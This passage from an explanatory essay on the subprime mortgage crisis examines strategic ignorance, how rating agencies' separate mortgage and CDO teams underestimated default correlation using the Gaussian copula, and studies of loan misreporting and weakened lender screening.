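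McGoey (2012) summarizes the argument in *Making a buck in a blind man's world* and identifies two ways in which ignorance was useful. Before the crisis, silence about unsettling facts let people carry on with profitable business. Afterwards, the same people could escape blame by saying that they hadn't known. She would ask "why would they want to notice it?" rather than why nobody noticed the danger. In openDemocracy's *The power of ignorance and the problem of abundance*, she adds a third use. Banks that did not know how much they stood to lose could strengthen their case for a rescue by warning governments that letting them fail would have unknown consequences.

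The economists and the sociologists agree that ignorance can be useful, but they describe different states of mind. Holmstrom's trader sees no sign of trouble and doesn't look because there is probably nothing worth finding. McGoey describes someone who has noticed a sign of trouble and would rather not have it confirmed, which is different from concealing a fault one already knows about.

| Explanation | What the person knows or believes | Why the person doesn't look or tell |
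|---|---|---|
| Information-insensitive debt | The collateral is ample | Looking would cost more than it could save |
| Strategic ignorance | Something may be wrong | Finding out would cost profit or a later excuse |
| Concealment | The loans are worse than described | Telling would cost the sale or lower the price |
| Trust in ratings | The rating is sound | The agency has already looked |

McGoey admits that deliberate ignorance is difficult to measure or prove. Someone who never orders a report leaves much less evidence than someone who hides one. The best examples in the record concern sellers and rating agencies. Clayton's former president said the agencies refused its data, and the JPMorgan executives refused to have every suspect loan checked. Both refusals fit strategic ignorance quite well, though the second borders on concealment because the staff had already reported what they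 found. There is much less evidence that buyers avoided information in this way.

### Why the sellers kept so much

MacKenzie finds that the losses on CDOs were concentrated at the core of the global financial system. Merrill Lynch and UBS lost billions on securities of the kind they produced. If opaque securities were mainly a way to sell to people who wouldn't ask questions, the banks that built them should have sold nearly all of them. A bank that had built a CDO already had the list of its assets and the payment rules, so it could investigate more easily than an outsider, and keeping a large share of the CDO gave it more to lose.

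Low capital requirements help explain why a bank would keep a super-senior tranche that paid little interest. The trading desk could also earn bonuses on the income while the bank's shareholders bore most of the risk. But this explanation holds only if senior managers thought a large loss was very unlikely, because they were mistaken about house prices, or didn't understand what the desk held, because knowledge was divided inside the bank.

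Resale is a weak explanation for some buyers too. Holmstrom writes that AAA subprime tranches were highly liquid until the summer of 2007. MacKenzie found that investors usually bought MBS and CDO tranches directly from the banks that had built them, often kept them, and resold them only on a limited scale. Both could be right if holders borrowed against the tranches. Being able to do so would have mattered to a bank or a SIV, but much less to a pension fund that bought a tranche to hold.

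### Calculation or trust

In *The Information View of Financial Crises*, a review of the evidence, Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020) list three implications of their theory. After a shock, lenders should ask for more collateral or lend less, rather than only charge a higher price. Some short-term debt should become worth investigating in a crisis. And money markets should be opaque, partly by design. Lenders refused structured securities in 2007, which fits the first two implications. But lenders who had simply trusted the ratings would have behaved much the same way once they stopped trusting them.

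The theory was also shaped partly by the crisis, so its fit with the events of 2007 doesn't count as a successful prediction. Gorton and George Pennacchi had argued in 1990 that debt suits uninformed traders, but the debt in their model was riskless, so the model did not allow for a crisis. Dang, Gorton and Holmström were circulating a draft of the new version by November 2009.

The BBB tranches offer a better test of this view. They were so thin that buyers who weighed the effort of investigating against the benefit would have examined them closely. The specialists who bought them before CDOs took over did so, but the CDOs that replaced those specialists spent less time on the loans, even though the tranches had not become any less sensitive to information.

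A CDO pooled a hundred such BBB tranches and sold a well-protected AAA claim on them. Defenders of the theory might point out that this claim is debt backed by debt. But in Dang and colleagues' proof, the debt that serves as good collateral has first claim on the assets behind it, whereas a BBB tranche is paid only after the tranches above it. The buyer of the AAA claim therefore had to estimate default correlation or trust the rating agency's estimate.

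## Whether correlated risk was lost between rating teams

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, the three main rating agencies, each had one team that rated mortgage-backed securities and another that rated the CDOs holding them. The CDO team took its colleagues' ratings as given and did not examine the underlying loans. MacKenzie argues that this division led the agencies to underestimate the chance that a CDO's holdings would fail together, and that hardly anyone there noticed.

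MacKenzie conducted 87 interviews with 77 people, including 36 who built, managed, brokered or traded the securities, 16 current or former rating-agency employees and 14 specialists in financial modeling. He found later interviewees through earlier ones, so they are not a representative sample, and most of those from the agencies had worked on CDOs rather than mortgages. Because people may remember a disaster in ways that flatter them, he compared their accounts with trade magazines and the agencies' technical reports from the time. He had also done 29 of the interviews before the crisis, although these dealt with CDOs of corporate debt.

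### Two teams with different methods

The mortgage teams based their ratings on past disasters. To earn an AAA rating from Standard & Poor's (S&P), an MBS tranche had to survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. That might mean defaults on 10 percent of a pool of ordinary mortgages, but 40 percent of a pool of risky subprime ones. The S&P team made almost no explicit estimate of how closely defaults were linked, because the scenario already assumed a national catastrophe.

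The CDO teams' early experience was with corporate debt, and in the 1990s they too relied on harsh scenarios and rules of thumb. Standard & Poor's, for example, lowered the rating of every debt from an industry that made up more than 8 percent of a CDO's pool, a practice known as "notching". Derivatives specialists at the banks then began building CDOs using mathematical models in which correlation was an explicit number. The agencies followed with models of this kind, Standard & Poor's in November 2001, Fitch in July 2003 and Moody's in May 2004.

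When banks began to build CDOs from mortgage securities, all three agencies gave the job of rating them to their CDO teams. Those teams already used colleagues' ratings of corporate bonds, so they could treat an MBS tranche as one more bond and keep their software largely unchanged. The banks found it harder to decide which group should build the CDOs. At one investment bank, the head of the mortgage group told the CDO group that it could not build such CDOs without his people, and the two groups eventually split the revenue equally.

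One interviewee said communication between the two teams at his agency was "very poor". MacKenzie doesn't think better relations would have been enough to prevent the error, since it would still have occurred if each team had kept to its usual method.

### How correlation enters the calculation

The new models were versions of the Gaussian copula, which describes how likely many debts are to default together. The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek developed the simplest version for large pools of similar loans. It gives every debt a random score:

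score = √ρ · *M* + √(1−ρ) · *Z*

*M* represents conditions that affect every debt, such as the state of the economy, and is the same for all of them. *Z* represents the luck of a single debt. Both come from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the scores of any two debts is ρ (rho). At ρ = 0 each debt depends only on its own luck, and at ρ = 1 all the debts survive or default together. A debt defaults if its score falls below a cutoff, which the modeler sets to give the right probability of default.

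In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, and the share of debts that default depends only on *M*. The chance that this share is greater than some level *x* is

P(*L* > *x*) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1−ρ) · Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √ρ )

where

- *L* is the share of the pool that defaults;
- *x* is the share whose probability we want to know;
- *p* is the probability that any one debt defaults;
- ρ is the correlation between scores;
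- Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *z*;
- Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, because a draw falls below −1.645 five percent of the time.

Suppose each BBB tranche in a CDO has a 5 percent chance of failing, and we want the chance that more than half of them fail. Then *p* is 0.05 and *x* is 0.5. Because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, the formula reduces to Φ(−1.645/√ρ).

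- If ρ = 0.3, this is Φ(−3.00), or about 0.13 percent.
- If ρ = 0.8, it is Φ(−1.84), or about 3.3 percent.

Each tranche is equally risky in both cases, but the chance of losing more than half of them rises from one in 750 to one in 30.

The same formula shows what happens to a rating. In 2006 the Standard & Poor's model assumed that a BBB mortgage security had a 0.488 percent chance of defaulting within three years, and an AAA security a 0.008 percent chance. The AAA tranches of the mezzanine CDO described earlier lose money if the pool loses more than 24 percent. If BBB tranches that default lose everything, the formula gives these results:

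| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the AAA tranches lose money within three years | Rating that would fit this chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.014% | AA+ |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | BBB+ |
| 0.8 | 0.56% | BBB- |

This simplified calculation leaves out some recovery after a default and the protection that surplus interest provides. A real model would include both, which could raise the result at a correlation of 0.3 from AA+ to AAA. At 0.8, the top three quarters of the CDO would be slightly more likely to suffer a loss than one of the BBB tranches inside it. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said a correlation of 0.5 would already have made mezzanine CDOs unprofitable to build.

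### Where the figure of 0.3 came from

Standard & Poor's used a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type. The figure came from its model for corporate debt, where it applied to two companies in the same industry. An interviewee told MacKenzie that the agency had chosen it partly because it gave results similar to those of the old notching rules.

The agencies had three ways of estimating correlation for companies, and none worked well for mortgage securities. Modelers could look at how two companies' share prices moved together, but an MBS tranche has no share price. They could study past defaults, but very few tranches had defaulted. They could infer it from the prices of insurance on the slices of an index, but no such index existed for subprime securities until February 2007. According to one interviewee, Standard & Poor's tried to estimate the correlation from its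 own records and found too little data for a reliable answer.

Moody's estimated correlation from how often its ratings of different securities had changed together. It assumed 0.22 for a pair of subprime securities and added 0.1 if both dated from the same year, for a total of about 0.3. Fitch relied on expert judgment and seems to have used 0.55. However, its model ran one year at a time and carried nothing over from the previous year for securities that survived. This made mass defaults rarer for any given correlation, so Fitch's 0.55 may have been no stricter in practice than the 0.3 at Standard & Poor's. Fitch also mattered less over time, as its share of CDO ratings fell from about 65 percent before 2004 to about 15 percent in 2006–2007.

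### How diversification counted twice

A company's bond carries a lot of risk specific to that company, such as a failed product or a dishonest manager. Pooling bonds from a hundred companies removes most of this risk, which is a good reason to rate the top slice of the pool higher than its average bond. An MBS tranche is already backed by thousands of loans, so most of its remaining risk comes from causes that affect many households at once.

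The copula shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the scores of any two loans have a correlation of only 0.05, whichever pools they are in. The correlation between the average scores of two separate pools of 4,000 loans is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/4,000) = 0.995.

Pools can therefore perform almost identically even when the loans in them have little in common. Real pools differed in their lenders and locations, so their true correlation would have been lower, but a correlation suited to two companies was the wrong starting point.

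The mortgage team gave credit to an MBS for spreading its risk across thousands of loans. The CDO team then gave credit to the CDO for spreading its risk across many MBS. According to MacKenzie, the two teams together often counted the benefit of diversification twice.

The agencies' own rules made the pools more alike. Their mortgage teams demanded more protection for a pool concentrated in one region, so securitizers spread each pool across the country. In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describe subprime securities as highly correlated "by design". They explain that a CDO gained little by holding securities from different banks, because each bank spread its loans nationally and packaged them soon after they were made. The CDO would have gained more if, for example, Citigroup had packaged loans mostly from the Northeast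 and Lehman loans mostly from California.

Cordell and colleagues also found that 5,496 BBB subprime securities appeared 36,901 times in the CDOs they studied, either directly or through credit default swaps. Each security appeared nearly seven times on average, so an investor who bought tranches of several CDOs to spread the risk could end up exposed to many of the same securities.

In about 2006, a few CDO specialists at one agency worked out how much correlation the standard method was missing, out of what one of them called "intellectual curiosity". They applied Vasicek's model to the mortgages themselves and adjusted its correlation until the results matched the usual ratings of MBS tranches, which took a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. They then distributed the simulated losses at random among the mortgage deals and recorded which BBB tranches failed together. The correlation between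 tranches came out at about 0.8.

The specialists were not responsible for rating CDOs of mortgage securities at the time. They also knew their method was simplistic, so they never wrote it up. The result depends on the recollection of people involved, and no outsider can check the calculation. But it suggests that staff at a rating agency could have found the problem with a model they already had.

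MacKenzie also considers what would have happened if a mortgage team had rated the whole CDO by its own method. The team would have combined the loans from all the pools and assumed defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. Under that assumption, most of the BBB tranches would probably have stopped paying, and the CDO could not have had large AAA tranches. He found no case of anyone doing this, and his interviewees still thought it impractical because of the computing it would require.

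### CDOs that stayed with one team

Banks also built CDOs out of tranches of corporate CDOs. These had the same two layers as a CDO of mortgage securities, but a single team rated both layers. That team combined the corporate debts from all the underlying CDOs and ran its model on the whole list, so it counted diversification only once. The model also accounted for companies whose debt appeared in several of the CDOs. The stricter method left less profit for the banks, and this market stayed far smaller than the market for CDOs of mortgage securities.

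The comparison supports MacKenzie's argument, because the agencies earned fees from both products but took the shortcut only where the work crossed from one team to another. But it is only one comparison, and the products differed in other ways. The CDO team had models for corporate debt, and a corporate CDO often contained only a hundred or so companies, while a CDO of mortgage securities could depend on hundreds of thousands of loans. The agencies may have skipped the drill-down because it was so much more work. The size of the two markets is even weaker evidence, because the supply of subprime mortgages was growing so fast.

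### How a second layer magnifies small errors

A CDO would have been sensitive to errors even if the agencies had chosen a better correlation. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and paid back half its value if it did. The scores of bonds in the same pool had a correlation of 0.2, and bonds in different pools were independent.

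Coval and colleagues cut each pool into three tranches. The junior tranche bore the first 6 percent of losses, the mezzanine tranche the next 6 percent, and the senior tranche the rest. The mezzanine tranches had a 2.07 percent chance of default and were rated BBB-. They then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and cut it the same way. The new junior tranche had a 57 percent chance of a loss, because it took a loss if even one of the 40 defaulted. Both tranches above it were rated AAA.

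The next step was to change the assumptions about the original bonds. The table gives the resulting ratings, without pluses and minuses.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
| First layer, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
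| Second layer, mezzanine | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| Second layer, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

If the bonds' default probability is 10 percent instead of 5, the first-layer senior tranche loses 0.01 percent of its expected value and the first-layer mezzanine tranche loses 8 percent. The second-layer mezzanine tranche, initially rated AAA, loses half of its expected value. The second-layer senior tranche is still rated AAA at a default probability of 10 percent but falls to B at 12.5 percent.

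The second layer is so sensitive because it consists entirely of thin slices from the first. When a few more bonds default in every pool, losses that used to stop in the junior tranches begin to reach the mezzanine tranches of many pools at once.

Coval and colleagues point out that a CDO of mortgage securities is also a second layer, but they chose their figures to resemble structured securities in general rather than the actual mortgage market. They also kept the pools independent throughout, so the correlations in the table are between bonds in the same pool, whereas the agencies' 0.3 was between tranches of different pools. Real mortgage pools were exposed to the same housing market, which would have made the upper tranches of the second layer riskier than in the simulation.

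The agencies also had little evidence for estimating the risk of the loans, because large-scale subprime lending was recent. Even an estimation error too small to change the rating of an MBS could have ruined a CDO.

### Whether fees explain the ratings

Assuming a low correlation would have helped the agencies keep the securitizers' business, but this is a weak explanation for the choice Standard & Poor's made in 2001. Subprime securities then made up only 30 to 40 percent of a typical CDO of this kind, and the rest might include car loans, credit card debt or aircraft leases. The agency assumed a correlation of 0.1 between different types of security, stricter than the zero it assumed between companies in different industries.

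Even for mortgages, a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious, and someone relying on the available data could have thought it too high. One estimate put the average correlation between losses on pairs of US mortgage pools at 0.06 for 1995 to 2002. House prices kept rising in those years, so the estimate was little guide to what would happen if they fell everywhere.

Outsiders did not object to the 0.3 figure either. They criticized Standard & Poor's for assuming no correlation between industries, but at least some considered 0.3 within an industry "overly conservative". The closest thing to a warning that MacKenzie found came from the analyst Mark Adelson, who argued in 2003 that the methods for rating both kinds of security understated correlation. But his example of higher correlation was a range of 0.25 to 0.4, which included the agency's 0.3.

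Keeping the 0.3 figure is harder to defend. By 2004, many of these CDOs held three quarters or more of their assets in subprime mortgage securities. In a pool that is 35 percent subprime, both securities are subprime in about one pair out of eight, compared with more than half of all pairs in a pool that is 75 percent subprime. The figure therefore affected the rating far more than it had in 2001. MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw this danger and ignored it for fees, and he thinks routine is the more plausible explanation. However, the facts that Standard & Poor's and Moody's accepted in their settlements show that commercial pressure affected their CDO ratings in other ways.

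In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), Dragon Yongjun Tang and John Griffin, whose later survey made the case for concealment, looked for such effects in the ratings themselves. They obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three agencies, which they do not name. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency's model would allow to be rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

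On average, the model allowed AAA ratings for 63.4 percent of a deal, but the agency gave them to 75.5 percent, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. The agency adjusted 84 percent of the deals upward. The adjustments were largest in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where the model allowed 42.6 percent and the agency added 26.8 points. In the fifth with the highest results, the agency added almost nothing.

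Griffin and Tang tested the reasons the agencies had given for departing from their models, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance, and found that they explained very little of the adjustments. The analysis of each deal's cash flows did not explain the adjustments either. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, so any judgment behind the adjustments did not make the ratings more accurate.

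Griffin and Tang found that the agency was also lenient in applying its published standards. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of its AAA ratings met only the standard for AA. They calculate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have received BBB ratings on average.

This is good evidence that the ratings were more generous than the agency's own model justified. It doesn't establish why, because Griffin and Tang could not see the discussions behind each rating and may have missed a legitimate reason for the adjustments. They also took the agency's correlations as given, so their results can't show whether 0.3 was an honest mistake.

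The agency's generosity does not seem to have been the main problem with CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities. The average adjustment for these was 8.1 points, the smallest for any type of CDO. The agency rated 79.8 percent of them AAA, and its model alone would have allowed about 72 percent. If the agency had ignored its clients' wishes and followed the model exactly, it would still have rated most of each CDO AAA.

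### How the securities performed

Cordell and colleagues identified 727 publicly traded CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities, issued from 1999 through 2007 and totaling $641 billion. They estimate that investors will have to write off $420 billion, or 65 percent of that total. By March 2011, 71 percent of those write-offs had already happened, so most of the estimate does not depend on a forecast. The losses range from 20 to 29 percent for CDOs issued through 2003 and reach 84 percent for those issued in 2007.

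The total is well above the $290 billion that the International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2008. It is a better measure of how badly the securities did than of what investors as a group lost, which it overstates. Some CDOs held tranches of others, so the same loss could count more than once. Nearly a third of the CDOs' assets were credit default swaps, on which one side's loss is the other side's gain.

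AAA tranches of subprime MBS did much better. The table compares the default rates Standard & Poor's assumed in its CDO model with the outcomes by July 2009 of subprime securities issued from 2005 through 2007.

| Original rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share that had defaulted by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
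| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB- | 0.881% | 66.67% |

Many of the AAA tranches had lost their rating by then, and some defaulted later, but the protection below them could absorb large losses. Mortgage defaults came close to the level in the mortgage teams' AAA scenario. Most of the AAA tranches survived, but the BBB tranches, which CDOs held, did not.

Cordell and colleagues calculate that in early 2007, when most analysts expected subprime pools to lose 3 to 5 percent, losses would have had to reach five to eight times that level to touch the AAA tranches of a typical subprime MBS. But if the BBB tranches failed together, losses of only 1.5 to 2.5 times the expected level would have made an entire mezzanine CDO worthless.

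The agencies' mortgage teams assumed a national disaster when they awarded an AAA rating, while their CDO teams used a correlation that implied most of the BBB tranches would almost never fail at once. This difference helps explain why AAA tranches of MBS mostly survived and those of CDOs mostly failed, a puzzle that Foote and colleagues left open.

Besides the error in correlation, the assumed default rate was much too low, and it depended on what the agencies expected of house prices. With the assumed rate of 0.488 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives a chance of about one in 2.7 million that 56 percent of a CDO's BBB tranches will default within three years. Raising the correlation to 0.8 increases the chance to about one in 660, which is still a rare event.

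If the CDO team had kept its correlation of 0.3 but used the 5 percent chance of failure for a BBB tranche that Lehman's forecasts implied, it would have calculated a 2.7 percent chance of the AAA tranches losing money. Lehman's figure covers the whole life of the pool rather than three years, but 2.7 percent is far too high for an AAA rating over either period. The CDO team never made that calculation because it received a letter grade from the mortgage team, and a BBB grade did not show how much the tranche depended on house prices.

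## Whether buyers could have checked the loans

Buyers could trace a CDO's holdings through each mortgage security to records of individual loans, so they did not have to rely on the credit rating alone. Whether this was worth doing depended on how much work it took and whether the records were accurate.

### What an investor could obtain

Foote and colleagues describe the market for mortgage investments as "awash in information". Besides averages, the prospectus for a pool had tables showing, for example, what share of borrowers had credit scores between 600 and 619, or had borrowed 95 to 99 percent of the house's value. Many issuers also supplied a record for each loan before the sale. Investors could identify even the loosest lending from the documentation codes. The code NINA meant that the lender had collected no information about the borrower's income or assets.

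After the sale, issuers provided free monthly reports on each loan's payment, interest rate, remaining balance and arrears, and on the dollar loss if the loan ended in foreclosure. Most investors preferred a version from LoanPerformance, a company that cleaned up the records of many lenders and put them in one format. They used this version with Intex, the cash-flow software described earlier.

All of this came from what lenders had recorded, and none of it included the reports from Clayton and other due-diligence firms.

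### Tracing a CDO to its loans

Abacus 2007-AC1, a synthetic CDO that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2007, was a fairly easy one to trace. It sold protection on 90 BBB subprime securities, about $22.2 million on each, for a total of $2 billion. A buyer could have checked it as follows:

1. Find the list of securities in the offer documents, which gave the CUSIP of each one, a nine-character code that identifies any North American security.
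2. Use the codes to look up the loans in LoanPerformance, with their original characteristics and current arrears.
3. Choose a path for house prices and estimate how many loans in each pool would default.
4. Enter the defaults in Intex to see how much each of the 90 securities would lose.
5. Add up the losses and compare them with the protection below the tranche on offer.

A buyer who took these steps would have learned which securities Abacus contained, but not who had picked them. The SEC charged Goldman with fraud, alleging that it had not properly disclosed the role of John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had helped choose the securities and was betting against the deal.

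Most CDOs took more work to check. Cordell and colleagues traced 727 of them through Intex. They held an average of 137 assets each, and 628 held at least one tranche of another CDO, which an analyst had to value first. Trustees reported the holdings inconsistently, and many listed a credit default swap twice, once under the real CUSIP and once under a dummy code. Intex did not always have a list of holdings from the day the deal closed, so Cordell and colleagues wrote a program to find the earliest one available. They filled other gaps from Bloomberg and from prospectuses that people in the industry gave them.

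Only ten of the 727 CDOs had no list of individual securities at all. Cordell and colleagues write that "everything was public and, therefore, knowable at any time". That seems right about the contents of a CDO, at least for a buyer who could pay for the software and employ people who knew how to use it. The researchers had a harder job than most buyers, since they had to cover a whole market and a buyer needed to examine only one deal. But a buyer had far less time, and a single run that modeled the loans under a CDO took hours.

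Knowing what a CDO held was not enough to estimate its losses accurately, because the estimate also depended on step 3, the assumption about house prices. In early 2008, after subprime borrowers had been defaulting in large numbers for a year, Goodman and colleagues made a similar estimate for 420 CDOs from the assets inside them. They expected the senior AAA tranches of mezzanine CDOs from 2006 and 2007 to lose 43 percent on average, but Cordell and colleagues later put the figure at more than 70 percent. If specialists could be this far off after the panic had started, a buyer who did the same work in 2006 could easily have concluded that a tranche was safe.

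### Whether the records were true

Several economists have checked the investors' data against other records of the same loans. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, used records from a credit bureau. They counted a loan as misrepresented if the bureau listed a second mortgage that was missing from the investors' data, or if the borrower's home address was not that of the house the loan had paid for. They found false information about the borrower's equity in the house in 7 to 14 percent of loans. These loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar ones. The false information appeared in securities from every reputable seller, and Piskorski and colleagues think it probably entered the data after the lender had made the loan, late in the chain.

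Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, found a much higher rate. About 48 percent of loans had a second mortgage missing from the data, an owner who falsely claimed to live in the house, or an inflated appraisal. Borrowers with such loans were 51 percent more likely to fall behind. Misreporting was about as common in loans with full documentation as in those with little, so an investor who bought only fully documented loans would have been no safer from false data.

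The two rates differ partly because the studies used different records and different loans. In the Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013), Foote, Gerardi and Willen examined an early draft of Griffin and Maturana's study. They consider the public deed records used in that draft more reliable than a credit bureau's records, because officials record a mortgage on or close to the day the lender makes it. In Piskorski and colleagues' draft, second mortgages were missing from the bureau's records as often as from the investors' records. But Griffin and Maturana left out refinance loans, which had far fewer false entries.

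Inflated appraisals are harder to identify than missing mortgages. The draft compared each appraisal with the estimate of an automated valuation model, a program that values houses, and counted the appraisal as too high if the program's estimate was more than 10 percent lower. An appraisal of $225,000 would fail if the estimate was below $202,500. Foote, Gerardi and Willen object that two honest people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar would also disagree. But honest disagreement should put appraisals below the program's estimate about as often as above it. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that appraisals were higher than the program's estimate 60 percent of the time, and 5 percent higher on average. Appraisals as a group were therefore too high, but many of those that failed the 10 percent test may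 have been honest.

Poor record-keeping, rather than an attempt to deceive investors, probably explains some of the false entries. *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, a preliminary draft by Yavas and Zhu, compares loans that lenders kept with loans they securitized. More than 27 percent of the kept loans and more than 33 percent of the securitized loans had a second mortgage, and the records left out over 40 percent of these second mortgages. A lender has no investor to deceive about a loan it keeps, although some lenders may have meant to sell loans that they ended up keeping.

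A buyer had the wrong figure whether or not the error was deliberate. Foote, Gerardi and Willen point out that a loan officer could have found many of the errors by looking up the borrower in public records. But an investor would have had to do this for several thousand loans, often in the few hours before a new deal sold out.

### How much the false records mattered

In another blog post, the Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue that misreporting had almost no effect on investors' losses. They take the highest figures from Piskorski and colleagues' draft, in which 15 percent of loans for house purchases were misrepresented and those loans were 1.6 times as likely to default. Someone who believed every record would then underestimate defaults by 9 percent:

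0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.6 = 1.09.

If this investor expected 8 percent of the loans to default, the true figure would be 8.72 percent. Defaults on subprime loans made in 2006 were about 40 percentage points higher than expected, so misreporting could explain at most 0.72 of those 40 points.

This calculation is too favorable to the sellers because it applies the extra 9 percent to a forecast made for good times. When house prices fell, defaults rose on both accurate and misreported loans. If misreported loans were still 1.6 times as likely to default, the gap between the two default rates became much larger in percentage points. The table adds this case to the original one, assuming that 48 percent of the loans defaulted (the forecast 8 percent plus the extra 40 points), and repeats both cases with Griffin and Maturana's figures.

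| | Figures in the Atlanta Fed post | Griffin and Maturana |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loans misreported | 15% | 48% |
| Extra risk on those loans | 60% | 51% |
| Defaults compared with a pool of accurate loans | 1.09 times | 1.24 times |
| Defaults due to misreporting if accurate loans default at 8% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Defaults due to misreporting if 48% of all loans default | 4.0 points | 9.4 points |

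The last row is an upper estimate because it is calculated as if misreporting caused all the extra defaults. Borrowers with misreported loans may have been riskier in other ways, and Griffin and Maturana counted late payments rather than defaults. Still, 4 to 9 points out of 40 is a meaningful share, although most of the error had other sources.

Foote, Gerardi and Willen make a stronger argument when they point out that misreporting hardly changed over time. In the draft by Griffin and Maturana, false claims that the borrower lived in the house rose only from about 11 percent of loans in 2002 to about 13 percent in 2006. Unreported second mortgages were less common in almost every quarter of the last boom years than in 2003 and 2004, and loans made in those two earlier years performed far better. These figures are evidence against the New York Attorney General's allegation, in a lawsuit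 against JPMorgan, that subprime lenders began cutting back on due diligence in early 2005.

Forecasts based on earlier loans therefore allowed for some misreporting, but only for the harm it did while house prices were rising. In 2003, a borrower with a hidden second mortgage could still sell the house at a profit, so the second mortgage added little to the default figures. An investor who relied on those figures would have underestimated the harm misreporting did once prices fell.

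### What the records did not contain

Even an accurate loan record leaves out most of what a lender could learn by talking to a borrower. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig argue that lenders stopped gathering this soft information as they sold more of their loans.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, and ten of them would default and cost the owner of the loan $20,000 each. Interviewing all 100 would cost the lender $20,000 and identify the ten. A lender that keeps its loans avoids $200,000 in losses by doing the interviews. Now suppose it sells 95 percent of its loans, chosen at random. Investors can't verify what it learned in the interviews, so they pay the same price for every loan with that score. The lender then avoids only $10,000 in losses on the loans it keeps, which is less than the interviews cost.

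Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of this change in securitized subprime loans made from 1997 through 2006. Over those years the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent. For each year they estimated

interest rate = α + β₁ × credit score + β₂ × loan-to-value ratio + ε,

where α, β₁ and β₂ are numbers chosen to fit that year's loans as closely as possible, and ε is the part of a borrower's rate that the formula can't account for. The credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially when the score was below 600. This is what we would expect if lenders had once adjusted the rate after talking to the borrower and later set it from a form.

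Another possible reason is that credit scores became better at measuring risk, so lenders needed less other information. Rajan and colleagues answer that better scores should have made defaults easier to predict, but they became harder to predict.

They showed this by fitting a statistical model to loans made from 1997 through 2000 and using it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan, prepayment penalty and level of documentation. It predicted that about 6 percent of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did. For loans made in 2006, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. Updating the model every year with newer loans reduced that error to 15.1 points. When they tried the same method on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitization had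 spread so far, the average error was close to zero.

The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom an interview would have been most useful. From 2003, they were also larger for low-documentation loans than for full-documentation loans, although both kinds were common in much the same zip codes.

House prices explain some of the failure, but they can't explain the error for 2004. A national index of house prices first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007, after the two-year period for those loans had ended. For the later loans, about half of the error remained when Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. House prices may explain more of the error than this test suggests, because the model's estimate of how prices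 affect defaults came from years in which prices mostly rose. Those years provided little evidence of what borrowers do when they owe more than the house is worth.

The study also has no direct measure of soft information. A hidden second mortgage would make the model predict too few defaults, much as a missing borrower interview would. Some of the error may therefore come from false records rather than from what the records left out.

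In Rajan and colleagues' theory, investors pay less for the loans because they realize that lenders have stopped checking borrowers. This explains why the loans got worse, but not why investors paid too much for them. The statistical models help explain the overpayment, because investors and rating agencies that forecast defaults from older loans were relying on data about borrowers whom lenders had chosen more carefully. The economist Robert Lucas had made a similar criticism of economic forecasting in 1976, arguing that a pattern in past data can break down when people change their behavior.

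### The test at a credit score of 620

Many things besides securitization changed between 1997 and 2006, so *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) compared loans made in the same years. Lenders could sell a low-documentation loan more easily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Loans just above that line defaulted roughly 10 to 25 percent more often than loans just below it, even though borrowers with slightly higher scores should default slightly less often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

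Griffin cites a later study by Keys, Seru and Vig that supports the idea of weaker checks. It found that loans just above the line were distinctly worse on facts the bank had not passed on to investors, such as whether the borrower was self-employed.

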